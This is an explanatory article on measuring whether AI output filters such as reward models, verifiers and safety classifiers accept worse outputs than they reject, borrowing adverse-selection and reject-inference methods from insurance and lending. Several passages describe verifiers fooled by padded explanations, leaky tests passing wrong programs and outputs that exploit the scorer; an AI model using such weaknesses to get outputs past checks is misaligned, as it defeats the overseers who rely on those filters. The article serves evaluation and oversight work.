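# Testing whether an AI output filter accepts worse outputs than it rejects

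## What it means for a filter to select adversely

An output filter is a rule, model or person that accepts some of an AI system's outputs and rejects the others. Developers use filters to decide which answers reach users, which code enters a product and which text a model trains on next. A filter selects adversely when the outputs it accepts are worse on average than the ones it rejects. The term comes from economics, where adverse selection is the tendency of insurance to attract the customers most likely to claim. Economists have several tests for it, based on the records of insurers and lenders, and most have a counterpart for AI. But the tests measure different things, and people who complain that a filter "admits worse outputs" may mean any of four things, two of which contradict each other.

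### The filters

Whatever produces the outputs, usually a language model and sometimes a person, is the generator. Four kinds of filter are common.

A reward model scores each output for quality. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter in a book published by Manning, describes the method of the same name, in which the generator writes several completions, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the generator only on the top ones. Best-of-N applies the same idea while the system is in use, by drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

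A verifier checks an output against something more definite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes answer checkers, which compare a final answer with a key; execution-based checkers, which run a program against tests or a proof through a proof checker; and language models that judge a response against a reference. During training, the verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers can reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. A checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and a thin set of tests may pass a broken program.

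A safety classifier labels text as safe or unsafe. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that handles both users' prompts and finished responses. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that combines the two checks. It sends prompts with a harm probability below 0.3 straight to the model and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes a response, and the filter releases it only if the response's own harm probability is below 0.5. Only this middle band yields both accepted and rejected outputs, because a blocked prompt produces no output.

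Human reviewers also act as filters, for instance when they decide whether a proposed code change enters a product. They may judge by readability, plausibility or passing tests instead of correctness, according to earlier research collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Review is also increasingly automated. At the firm described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

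### Used cars, insurance and loans

The classic account of adverse selection is *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is good, but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Because that price is more than a bad car (a "lemon") is worth but less than a good one is worth, owners of good cars keep them off the market.

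In Akerlof's numerical example, adverse selection prevents all trade. Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Since buyers value the cars more than owners do, every car should be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at any price p up to 2, because the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

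The same logic applies to insurance, except that the buyer is the better-informed party. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for people over 65. Applicants know more about their own health than the company does, so as the premium rises, those who still buy are increasingly sure they will need it, and the average health of applicants gets worse. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, found a similar effect in lending. Suppose safe borrowers will pay interest only up to some rate and risky borrowers will pay more. If a bank raises its rate just past the safe group's limit, it loses all of its safe borrowers, so the stricter terms leave it with a worse set of loans and a lower expected return.

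### What carries over, and what does not

For a filter, an output corresponds to the applicant, acceptance to the policy or loan, and a defect to the claim or default. The filter's threshold is roughly like the premium or interest rate, because raising it reduces the number of outputs accepted.

The comparison with insurance is loosest on who does the selecting. Insurance customers select themselves, using what they know. Here the filter selects, and the generator need not know that an output is bad, so any adverse selection has to come from what the filter responds to. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 language models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more readily the verifier accepted wrong ones. The two models plausibly share a blind spot, which would let errors through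 even if the solver has no private knowledge of them.

A blind spot alone weakens a filter but does not make it select adversely. Accepted outputs will be worse than rejected ones only if defects, or something correlated with defects, raise the chance of acceptance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) includes a small example of a verifier that cannot detect padding and so prefers explanations that cite everything to explanations that cite precisely. It picks the worse text in pairs of that kind, but across all the test pairs it still picks the better one about four times in five.

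Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, point out that insurance customers differ in caution as well as in risk. In American long-term care insurance, cautious people are more likely to buy coverage and less likely to end up in a nursing home, so the insured can be lower-risk than the uninsured. Economists call this advantageous selection. Whether hidden information leads to adverse or advantageous selection depends on how the trait that drives the decision to buy relates to cost. Similarly, whether a filter selects adversely depends on how the features it selects for relate to quality.

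Being insured can change how people behave, which is called moral hazard. This problem mostly doesn't arise when filtering finished outputs, because accepting a text doesn't change it, though a generator trained against the filter may change.

### One table of counts

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, and someone determines which are good by a standard independent of the filter. The choice of standard can change whether the same filter counts as sound or adverse. Gupta and Joshi note, for example, that accepting a correct answer reached through faulty steps is wrongful if the designer cares about reasoning, but rightful if only the answer matters.

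| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Bad | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Six quantities describe this table.

- The acceptance rate α is the share of all outputs that the filter accepts: 600/1,000 = 0.60.
- The base rate π is the share of all outputs that are good, before any filtering: 800/1,000 = 0.80.
- Accepted quality p1 is the share of good outputs among the accepted: 450/600 = 0.75.
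- Rejected quality p0 is the share of good outputs among the rejected: 350/400 = 0.875.
- The true-positive rate T is the share of good outputs that the filter accepts: 450/800 = 0.5625.
- The false-positive rate F is the share of bad outputs that the filter accepts: 150/200 = 0.75.

This filter is adverse, though its accepted outputs alone don't show it. Three in four of them are good, but accepting 600 outputs at random would have given four in five.

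### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a filter admits worse outputs could mean that:

1. accepted outputs are worse than rejected ones (p1 < p0);
2. accepted outputs are worse than a random draw from everything the generator produced (p1 < π);
3. the marginal accepted outputs, those that a slightly higher threshold would have excluded, are worse than the other accepted ones;
4. accepted quality falls as the filter gets stricter.

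Economists also use more than one comparison. *The IO of Selection Markets* (Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney, 2021) defines an insurance product as adversely selected when its buyers cost more to insure than people drawn at random from the market. Checking this directly requires cost data on people who never bought the product, so researchers often compare customers who chose more cover with customers who chose less.

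For a filter, the comparison with rejected outputs and the comparison with a random draw always agree in sign. The base rate is a weighted average of the two qualities:

π = α·p1 + (1 − α)·p0

Subtract both sides from p1 and collect terms:

p1 − π = (1 − α)(p1 − p0)

If the filter rejects any outputs, 1 − α is positive, so the two differences have the same sign or are both zero. In the table, 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, and 0.40 × (0.75 − 0.875) is also −0.05. The identity holds for the average of any quality score, so outputs don't have to be classed as simply good or bad.

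The gap between accepted and rejected outputs can be much larger than the gap between accepted outputs and the base rate. Suppose a safety filter blocks 1% of responses, and the responses it accepts are 20 percentage points worse than those it rejects. Accepted quality is then only 0.2 points below the base rate, so anyone comparing those two numbers will probably miss the problem. Best-of-64 rejects 63 of every 64 outputs, so the two gaps are nearly equal.

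With a good/bad standard, both comparisons also amount to T being smaller than F. Of all outputs, a share α·p1 is both good and accepted, so T = α·p1/π, and in the same way F = α(1 − p1)/(1 − π). Subtracting gives

T − F = α(p1 − π) / [π(1 − π)]

Everything on the right except p1 − π is always positive, so T − F has the same sign as p1 − π. An adverse filter therefore accepts bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones. In the example, the formula gives 0.60 × (−0.05)/0.16 = −0.1875, which matches 0.5625 − 0.75. Machine-learning researchers use both quantities under other names. Lu and colleagues call p1 − π "verifier gain" and use it to predict how much a system improves when it draws answers until the verifier accepts one. Across 144 solver–verifier pairs, the prediction tracked the measured improvement, and did so more closely when the system had ten attempts than when it had three. T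 − F is Youden's index, or J.

Claims 3 and 4, which concern the margin, are opposites. Suppose a stricter threshold drops a small share δ of all outputs, and a fraction m of those are good. Accepted quality changes by δ(p1 − m)/(α − δ). Tightening the filter therefore improves quality if these marginal outputs are worse than the accepted average and lowers it if they are better.

The last outputs a good filter accepts should be its weakest. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) proves that, at a fixed acceptance rate, accepted quality is highest when the filter takes the outputs most likely to be correct. Weak marginal outputs are therefore a sign that the filter ranks properly. Adverse selection in insurance has the opposite pattern. In the textbook case that Einav and Finkelstein describe, the marginal buyer is cheaper to insure than the other buyers, and a price rise drives out the low-risk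 buyers first. Similarly, a filter selects adversely if the quality of its accepted outputs falls as it becomes stricter.

A filter is not necessarily adverse overall if raising its threshold lowers the quality of the outputs it accepts. Suppose 300 outputs have high scores, 300 middling and 400 low, with good shares of 0.85, 0.95 and 0.60, so that π is 0.78. Accepting the top two bands gives p1 = 0.90 and p0 = 0.60. Accepting only the top band lowers p1 to 0.85, but p0 is then 0.75, so the accepted outputs are still better than the rejected ones. The filter has become too strict, perhaps because some of the highest scores go to outputs that exploit the scorer. A higher threshold can also raise p1 while the filter remains adverse. With good shares of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.90, the same change raises p1 from 0.60 to 0.70, but p0 is still higher, at about 0.73. The accepted outputs are guaranteed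 to be worse than a random draw at every stricter threshold only if p1 falls at each step, starting from a threshold that accepts everything.

### Adverse, useless and merely poor

A filter with T = F is useless. It accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, so p1, p0 and π coincide, and the filter throws away volume without changing quality. Here are three filters that each accept 600 of the same 1,000 outputs, 800 of them good:

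| Filter | Good accepted | Bad accepted | T | F | p1 | p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 560 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.933 | 0.600 |
| Useless | 480 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Adverse | 450 | 150 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

Useless filters are easy to build by accident. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on 512 school mathematics questions, with 32 sampled answers to each. The base rate of correct answers was 0.209. Choosing among the 32 with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 0.772, while a verifier that checked only the format of the answer raised it to just 0.213. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a verifier checked only the final decision word, which faithful and unfaithful explanations both contained. It ranked the worse of two texts higher with probability 0.504 (counting ties as one half), which is about chance.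 For a filter that only accepts or rejects, this probability equals (1 − J)/2, so a value of one half indicates a useless filter and a value clearly above one half indicates an adverse one.

An adverse filter, by contrast, does contain information, but with the sign reversed. If the decisions of the filter in the table were swapped, it would accept 400 outputs with a quality of 0.875. Used as it is, the filter does harm, above all in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier and found that the model improves when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets steadily worse when it is negative. They then trained a small language model to write Python, corrupting the rewards by set amounts, and saw the change from improvement to decline at about J = 0. The type of error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report from the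 same work that at J = 0.3 the model reached 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

A high share of bad outputs among those accepted is weak evidence that a filter is adverse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tasks whose tests let wrong programs pass. On the leakiest tasks, in groups of attempts where some passed and some failed, 94.6% of the passing programs were wrong. That p1 is very poor, but if the tests pass every correct program, the filter isn't adverse, because T equals 1 and F cannot exceed it. For example, if 5% of programs are correct, T = 1 and F = 0.5, more than 90% of accepted programs are wrong, compared with 100% of rejected ones.

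## What acceptance records can show when rejected outputs are never checked

A typical pipeline logs which outputs the filter accepted, and someone may check a sample of those because they reach users. Rejected outputs often go unchecked. These records usually can't show whether the filter accepts worse outputs than it rejects, however many outputs they cover. The main exception is a test that sends the filter batches of outputs whose quality differs by a known amount.

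### The acceptance rate alone

The acceptance rate depends on the filter's true-positive and false-positive rates and on the base rate:

α = Tπ + F(1 − π)

In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this equation to calculate how many answers a system draws on average if it keeps drawing until a verifier accepts one. The average is 1/α, where α is the acceptance rate. A log that records only the number of draws per accepted answer is therefore enough to calculate α. For example, if the average is 2.5 draws, α is 0.40.

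The acceptance rate alone cannot determine the three unknowns on the right of the equation. The sound, useless and adverse filters compared in the previous section all accepted 600 of the same 1,000 outputs, and the base rate was 0.80 in all three cases, so knowing both numbers would not distinguish them. Changes over time are also ambiguous. If the acceptance rate falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the generator may have got worse under a sound filter or better under an adverse one, or the filter may have become stricter.

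### Adding the quality of accepted outputs

Now suppose that reviewers check the accepted outputs, so that p1 is available too. In the earlier identity π = αp1 + (1 − α)p0, rejected quality p0 could still be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

αp1 ≤ π ≤ αp1 + 1 − α

If a filter has α = 0.3 and p1 = 0.8, it accepts 300 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 240 of those are good and 60 are bad. They don't know how many of the 700 rejected outputs are good, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.94. At 0.24, the filter has accepted every good output and few of the bad ones (T = 1, F about 0.08). At 0.94, it has accepted every bad output and only about a quarter of the good ones (F = 1, T about 0.26). The filter helps if the base rate is below 0.80 and harms if it is above, and the acceptance records can't show which is the case.

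The interval always contains p1, the value at which the filter is useless, because the lower limit αp1 is never above p1 and the upper limit exceeds p1 by (1 − α)(1 − p1), which is never negative. The records can rule out that the rejected outputs are better only when every accepted output is good, and that they are worse only when every accepted output is bad. The width of the interval is 1 − α, and collecting more records of the same kind does not reduce it.

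By the same algebra, accepted quality can fall short of a random draw by at most (1 − α)(1 − p1), which is 14 percentage points in the example. If a filter accepts 99% of outputs and 95% of the accepted outputs are good, the largest possible shortfall is 0.05 percentage points.

Lenders' records have this form, with repayment in place of quality. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) gives the counts for a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and had 169 defaults, and for the 2014 applications to Lending Club, an American lending platform. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives Lending Club's counts for 2012. The bounds below count every funded loan that did not default as good.

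| Records | Applications | α | p1 | Lowest π | Highest π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank | 9,780 | 0.409 | 0.958 | 0.392 | 0.983 |
| Lending Club, 2012 | 390,644 | 0.137 | 0.838 | 0.114 | 0.978 |
| Lending Club, 2014 | 1,839,397 | 0.121 | 0.816 | 0.099 | 0.978 |

The 2014 file is almost five times the size of the 2012 file, yet its interval is slightly wider, because the platform funded a smaller share of applications. Given what people know about lending, it would be surprising if these lenders were turning away their best customers, but the counts are no evidence against it.

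One way to narrow the interval is to assume that the filter is not very selective. Bücker considers an assumption of this type, under which a good application is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same recorded characteristics, and a bad one is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a good one. For the filter with α = 0.3 and p1 = 0.8, limiting the ratio between T and F to 1.65 in either direction puts the base rate between 0.71 and 0.87. This interval is much shorter but still contains 0.80. Any such limit would also leave 0.80 inside the interval, because it restricts how far apart T and F are but not which is larger.

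An outside estimate of the base rate π would give the quality of rejected outputs, p0 = (π − αp1)/(1 − α), where α is the acceptance rate and p1 is the quality of accepted outputs. If the same generator had scored 0.65 on a fair sample of the same tasks, p0 in the example would be (0.65 − 0.24)/0.7, or about 0.59. This is below the accepted quality of 0.8, so the filter would be sound. The estimate has to be accurate, because an error in π is multiplied by 1/(1 − α) in p0. For a filter that accepts 99% of outputs, an error of one percentage point in π moves p0 by 100 points.

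The bounds can also reveal inconsistent figures. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the applicants it accepted, 61% repaid, against 34% in a sample it approved at random. The data file contains 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applications, an acceptance rate of 69%. At that rate, at least 42% of all applicants would have to be people who would repay. This contradicts the 34%, so the file cannot have the same mix of accepted and rejected applicants as the population the random sample represents. The historical acceptance rates that Kozodoi and colleagues report, 20% to 40%, are consistent with the 34% and imply that between 16% and 27% of rejected applicants would have repaid.

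### Batches of known quality

Collecting the terms in π turns the equation for the acceptance rate into

α = F + (T − F)π

As long as T and F stay the same, the acceptance rate is a linear function of the base rate, with slope T − F. Two batches with different, known base rates are enough to determine the line.

Suppose a tester sends through one batch in which 40% of outputs are good, and the filter accepts 50% of it. In a second batch 70% are good, and the filter accepts 44%. Then

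T − F = (0.44 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.40) = −0.20

F = 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.58

T = 0.58 − 0.20 = 0.38

The filter is adverse, and the tester learned this without knowing whether any particular output was good. The tester can then apply the two rates to ordinary traffic. If the filter accepts 46% of live outputs, the base rate of good outputs in that traffic is (0.46 − 0.58)/(−0.20) = 0.60. It follows that about 50% of accepted outputs and about 69% of rejected outputs are good.

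Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that one unlabelled set of items does not allow an unbiased estimate of an arbitrary classifier's error. Two sets do, if their shares of positive items differ and the analyst knows those shares and the share in the population of interest. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021) notes that nobody can learn the shares from the unlabelled items without further assumptions. A tester might have them from an earlier audit, or from a benchmark that publishes a model's total score but not its marks on each question. A tester who has a label for each output can count T and F directly instead.

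Finding only the sign of T − F takes less information than finding its value. The difference between the two batches' acceptance rates equals (T − F) times the difference between their base rates. A tester who knows only that the second batch is better can therefore tell that T − F is positive if the filter accepts a larger share of that batch, and negative if it accepts a smaller share. *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) points out that knowing how two shares compare is generally much easier than knowing their exact values. If the tester is wrong about which batch is better, the inferred sign will also be wrong.

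The batches should differ widely in quality. In the example, with 1,000 outputs per batch and the base rates treated as exact, the 95% margin of error on T − F is about ±0.15, so the result of −0.20 is distinguishable from zero. If the base rates had differed by 5 points instead of 30, the same filter's acceptance rate would have differed by only one point between batches, and the tester would have needed about 19,000 outputs per batch to distinguish the result from zero.

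The test assumes that T and F, the rates at which the filter accepts good and bad outputs, are the same in both batches. This assumption is a harder problem than sample size, because the obvious way to get batches of different quality is to use a weak model and a strong one, which is likely to break it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers catch far fewer of a strong generator's errors than of a weak one's, while accepting only slightly more of its correct answers. F is then higher in the better batch, which raises that batch's acceptance rate and makes the filter look sounder than it is.

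The distortion can reverse the test's result. Suppose 40% of the weak model's outputs are good and the filter has T = 0.40 and F = 0.50 on them, so it accepts 46%. Suppose 70% of the strong model's outputs are good and the filter has T = 0.42 and F = 0.75 on them, so it accepts about 52%. The filter is adverse on both models, since T is below F each time. But the strong model's acceptance rate is 5.9 points higher and its share of good outputs is 30 points higher, so the test estimates T − F as about +0.20.

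A third batch offers a partial check, because three batches with the same T and F must lie on a line. In this example, a third model halfway between the first two on all three figures would have an acceptance rate only 1.7 points above the line through their batches, and detecting that gap would take nearly 5,000 outputs per batch. Using one model for both batches, with easier tasks in one, does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognise correct answers more readily on easy problems, so T would rise with the base rate, and the bias would again favour the filter.

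Planting errors in good outputs gives the tester full control over the base rate, but it measures F on the wrong errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the chance of wrongful acceptance as a property of each error and argues for measuring it only on mistakes that the generator itself makes. A verifier may be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. The most defensible batches therefore mix good and bad real outputs in different proportions, all from one generator on one set of tasks. Someone has to label the outputs before mixing them, so this method is mainly useful when the filter belongs to an outside supplier who reports only totals.

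### Selective labels

Lenders have had the same gap in their records for decades, because a bank sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it arises wherever the decision to accept someone also determines whether their outcome can be observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, job and school admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as examples. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem. A tool that predicts how defendants will behave before trial has no outcomes for those the judge kept in jail.

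AI developers are usually better placed than lenders, because someone can still read and grade a rejected output, whereas a refused loan never produces a repayment record. The closest equivalents to a refused loan are prompts that a safety filter blocks before the generator writes anything, and rejected code whose faults would have appeared only in use.

Lenders cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they have developed methods for estimating it, called reject inference. Most of these methods assume that repayment data are "missing at random", meaning that among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay and those who would not are equally likely to be accepted. The assumption fails when loan officers override the score because of something they know that isn't in the file. For this reason, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic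 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies such decisions, derives only bounds on some quantities when the decision maker saw information missing from the records.

### How reject inference fills the gap

Reweighting, also called augmentation, uses accepted applicants to represent similar rejected ones. As Crook and Banasik (2002) describe it in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, the analyst sorts applicants into bands by their acceptance score and weights each accepted applicant by the total number of applicants in the band divided by the number accepted. If a band has 100 accepted applicants, 80 of them good, and 300 rejected ones, each accepted applicant counts four times, and the method in effect assumes that 240 of the rejected applicants are good.

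Reweighting sets the quality of rejected outputs equal to that of accepted outputs in the same score band, so it can find a difference only between bands. It will miss an adverse filter that accepts the worse outputs among those with the same score.

The method also needs accepted cases in every band, and a strict threshold leaves none below the line. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (2007), Banasik and Crook call it paradoxical that perfect knowledge of the acceptance rule makes the correction impossible. Many AI filters use such a rule, comparing a score with a cut-off. Lending Club did too. In 2014 it funded nobody with a credit score below 662, and 66% of the applications it declined were below that floor. Even without a strict threshold, there may be too few accepted cases. The German bank accepted only 6.5% of new customers, and in Bücker's reanalysis one accepted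 applicant had to represent 307. After weighting, the 4,000 accepted loans carried about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Such thin overlap may be part of the reason standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when no hidden factor is at work, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova observe in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

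Analysts can estimate outcomes for rejected cases by extrapolating from accepted ones. In lending, the analyst fits a model of repayment on accepted applicants, uses it to classify the rejected ones as good or bad, and then fits a new model on everyone. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, criticise the assumption that the behaviour of accepted clients carries over to rejected ones, who may be quite different. When the question is whether a filter rejects better outputs than it accepts, making that assumption is close to assuming the answer. In the previous section's example, the good shares were 0.70 for high scores, 0.50 for middling ones and 0.90 for low ones. An analyst who sees outcomes only for the top two groups would continue the downward trend and predict about 0.30 for the rejected group. The filter would then look clearly sound even though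 it is adverse.

Some methods allow for hidden factors. In parcelling, the analyst assigns rejected applicants a higher default rate than accepted applicants with similar scores, using judgement to decide how much higher. A bivariate probit model estimates acceptance and repayment together and lets their unexplained parts be correlated, assuming that those parts follow a normal distribution. Another method uses a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but does not directly affect acceptance.

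Bücker shows why lenders' files rarely contain a characteristic that predicts default but doesn't affect acceptance. If the lender's score is the best available predictor of default, it already uses every characteristic that helps predict default, so each of them affects acceptance. An earlier study of the German bank used the number of months at the current address, which had almost no effect on acceptance but turned out to be almost useless for predicting default too. The resulting estimate gave a good applicant 939 times the odds of acceptance of a bad one with the same characteristics. Bücker's rough 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and the 99% range has no lower end, so it includes the possibility that the bank prefers bad risks. A reward model trained to predict quality should present the same difficulty, because anything it can use to predict quality will also affect its score.

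Another approach is to find real outcomes for rejected applicants elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of people whose mortgage applications failed and finds that they fell behind on other types of credit within 24 months more often than successful applicants did. This replaces an assumption about how people would behave with one about how well falling behind on a credit card, for example, predicts a mortgage default, which seems safer.

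### How accurate the estimates were

A few researchers have had data on people whom a lender would normally have refused. Crook and Banasik used 1997 applications to a British lender that had, for a period, turned away almost nobody. They scored 9,668 applicants from England and Wales with a model built on Scottish ones, and could then treat any top-scoring share as the accepted group. In the top fifth, 89.2% were good. With only that figure, the base rate (the share of all applicants who were good) could be anywhere from 17.8% to 97.8%. It was actually 66.6%, and 61% of the other four-fifths were good, so the accepted group was better than the rejected group.

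A new model trained on the top fifth classified 89.3% of applicants correctly when tested on others from the top fifth, but only 70.2% when tested on everyone. Neither reweighting nor extrapolation improved on this, and both gave 69.8%. Crook and Banasik judged extrapolation "both useless and harmless". Reweighting also lowered the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the model ranks applicants, from 0.782 to 0.737. Resetting only the cut-off, using the true share of good applicants in the whole population, did help. It raised the share classified correctly to 72.6%, most of the way to the 73.7% achieved by a model trained on all applicants.

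Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine corrections on 1,967 randomly approved loans, and only four ranked above ignoring rejected applicants. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad did worst, raising the share of bad loans among those the new model would accept from 23.9% to 31.4%. Reweighting lowered it slightly, to 23.5%, and their own method, which labels only selected rejected applicants, lowered it to 22.1%. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some practitioners attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate gains.

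Their most successful technique for evaluating a new model was to draw outcomes for rejected applicants at random, using probabilities from an existing scorecard, and average over many draws. This cut the typical error in estimating the model's area under the curve from 0.123 to 0.011, but at a lender whose scores did separate good borrowers from bad. Someone who uses the scores of the filter under test to estimate the quality of rejected outputs is assuming that the filter ranks outputs correctly, and will therefore tend to conclude that it is sound.

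These studies test whether reject inference produces a better scorecard, not whether the old one was adverse. They still give little reason to trust it to detect an adverse scorecard. Both lenders had sound filters, which is when it is safest to assume that lower scores mean worse applicants, yet most corrections did no better than leaving the rejected applicants out. Observing a few rejected applicants may be cheaper than modelling them all. In experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to diagnose how badly selection had distorted the lender's view of its applicants.

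## Sampling rejected outputs and testing the difference

The most direct way to test whether a filter accepts worse outputs than it rejects is to label random samples of accepted and rejected outputs and compare the labels. Detecting a difference takes a few hundred labels if it is large and thousands if it is small.

### The procedure

1. Fix the population and the period. The verdict will apply to one generator, one version of the filter, one kind of traffic and one range of dates. Take accepted and rejected outputs from the same dates, as Kozodoi and colleagues advise for loan applications. Otherwise a change in the traffic can look like a difference between the groups.
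2. Choose the sample sizes, then draw that many accepted and that many rejected outputs at random. The pipeline has to store its rejected outputs for this to be possible.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and give them to labellers who don't know what the filter decided.
4. Subtract the share of good outputs among the rejected (p0) from the share among the accepted (p1), and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference.
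5. Call the filter adverse if the whole interval is below zero and sound if it is all above. If the interval contains zero, the test has not settled the question.

Suppose a pipeline produces 100,000 outputs in a month and the filter accepts 60,000. Labellers check 400 accepted outputs and find 300 good, then 400 rejected outputs and find 350 good. The difference is 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125, and its standard error is

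√(0.75 × 0.25/400 + 0.875 × 0.125/400) = 0.027

The interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.178 to −0.072. It is entirely below zero, so the filter is adverse. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the same calculation to compare two language models that answered different questions. The result depends on the accuracy of the labels, and it doesn't show whether one group had harder prompts.

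In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had every output labelled, whether the filter accepted or rejected it. Their generator continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier was supposed to reject any sentence that injured a character. Contractors who didn't know where the texts came from labelled each of 100,033 texts twice, with a third label to settle disagreements, and found injuries in 2,447. The original classifier accepted two of these and rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. The filter therefore accepted better outputs than it rejected, since about 99.997% of accepted outputs were harmless, compared with 91% of rejected ones.

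A hundred labels from each group would usually have been enough to tell whether a filter accepted worse outputs than it rejected. Comparing one good filter with another was much harder. Even with 100,033 labelled texts, the best and worst of the four classifiers differed by only one missed injury.

### Labelling offline or letting some outputs through

Labellers can grade most rejected outputs offline, but some faults appear only in use, such as advice that a customer finds useless. To measure these faults, a developer can use a random bypass, which releases a small random share of outputs whether or not the filter accepts them. A bypass can also send the random share to labellers without releasing it.

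The payments company Stripe has let through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the method with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018. Of a million payments, the model accepts 900,000, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but Stripe lets through a random 5% of them, and 4,000 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. So 98.9% of the payments the model accepts are legitimate, compared with about 20% of those it would block.

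The bypass in this example raises the number of frauds that get through from 10,000 to 14,000. Releasing 50 payments would be enough to test only whether the filter is adverse. About 10 of them would be legitimate, giving an interval for rejected quality of roughly 9% to 31%, far below the 98.9% for accepted payments. Stripe had reason to release more because it also used the results to train new models and compare possible thresholds.

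Lenders that bypass their filter take on more defaults. The Spanish lender in the previous section had roughly 530 more bad loans among the 1,967 it granted at random than it would have had among the same number of normally accepted ones. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, call such a sample very costly, but it allowed a comparison that the lender's ordinary records could not. They ranked a set of scoring models by performance on accepted applicants and again by performance on the random sample, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.01.

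That sample covered all applicants, so it measures the base rate rather than rejected quality. As shown earlier, subtracting either one from accepted quality gives a difference with the same sign. If both sets of loans came from the same pool of applicants, accepted quality was 27 percentage points above the base rate, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Releasing rejected outputs is unacceptable when a single bad one could do serious harm, for instance by giving working instructions for a weapon or deleting a customer's data. Releasing only a very small fraction doesn't solve this. If a filter rejects a million outputs a week and 80% are dangerous, releasing one in a thousand lets through 800 dangerous outputs a week. The developer should instead label such outputs offline, limit access to a few people, and run rejected code in an isolated environment. If the filter blocks prompts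 before the generator answers, the developer can generate the missing responses in a closed system and label them there.

In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) build a bypass without release into a system for checking answers. A cheap verifier accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to an expensive check. The system also sends a small random share of the confident acceptances and rejections to the expensive check, without changing the decision. Without these checks on confident acceptances, a threshold that was too lenient could keep admitting wrong answers, and the system would have no information to correct it.

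### How many labels

Before drawing a sample, the tester should decide what difference would matter and calculate how many labels it takes to detect it. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test will detect a difference of the stated size four times in five, and will report a difference one time in twenty when there is none. The number of labels per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

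where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Quality of one group | Quality of the other | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 290 |
| 70% | 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% | 72% | 8,100 |
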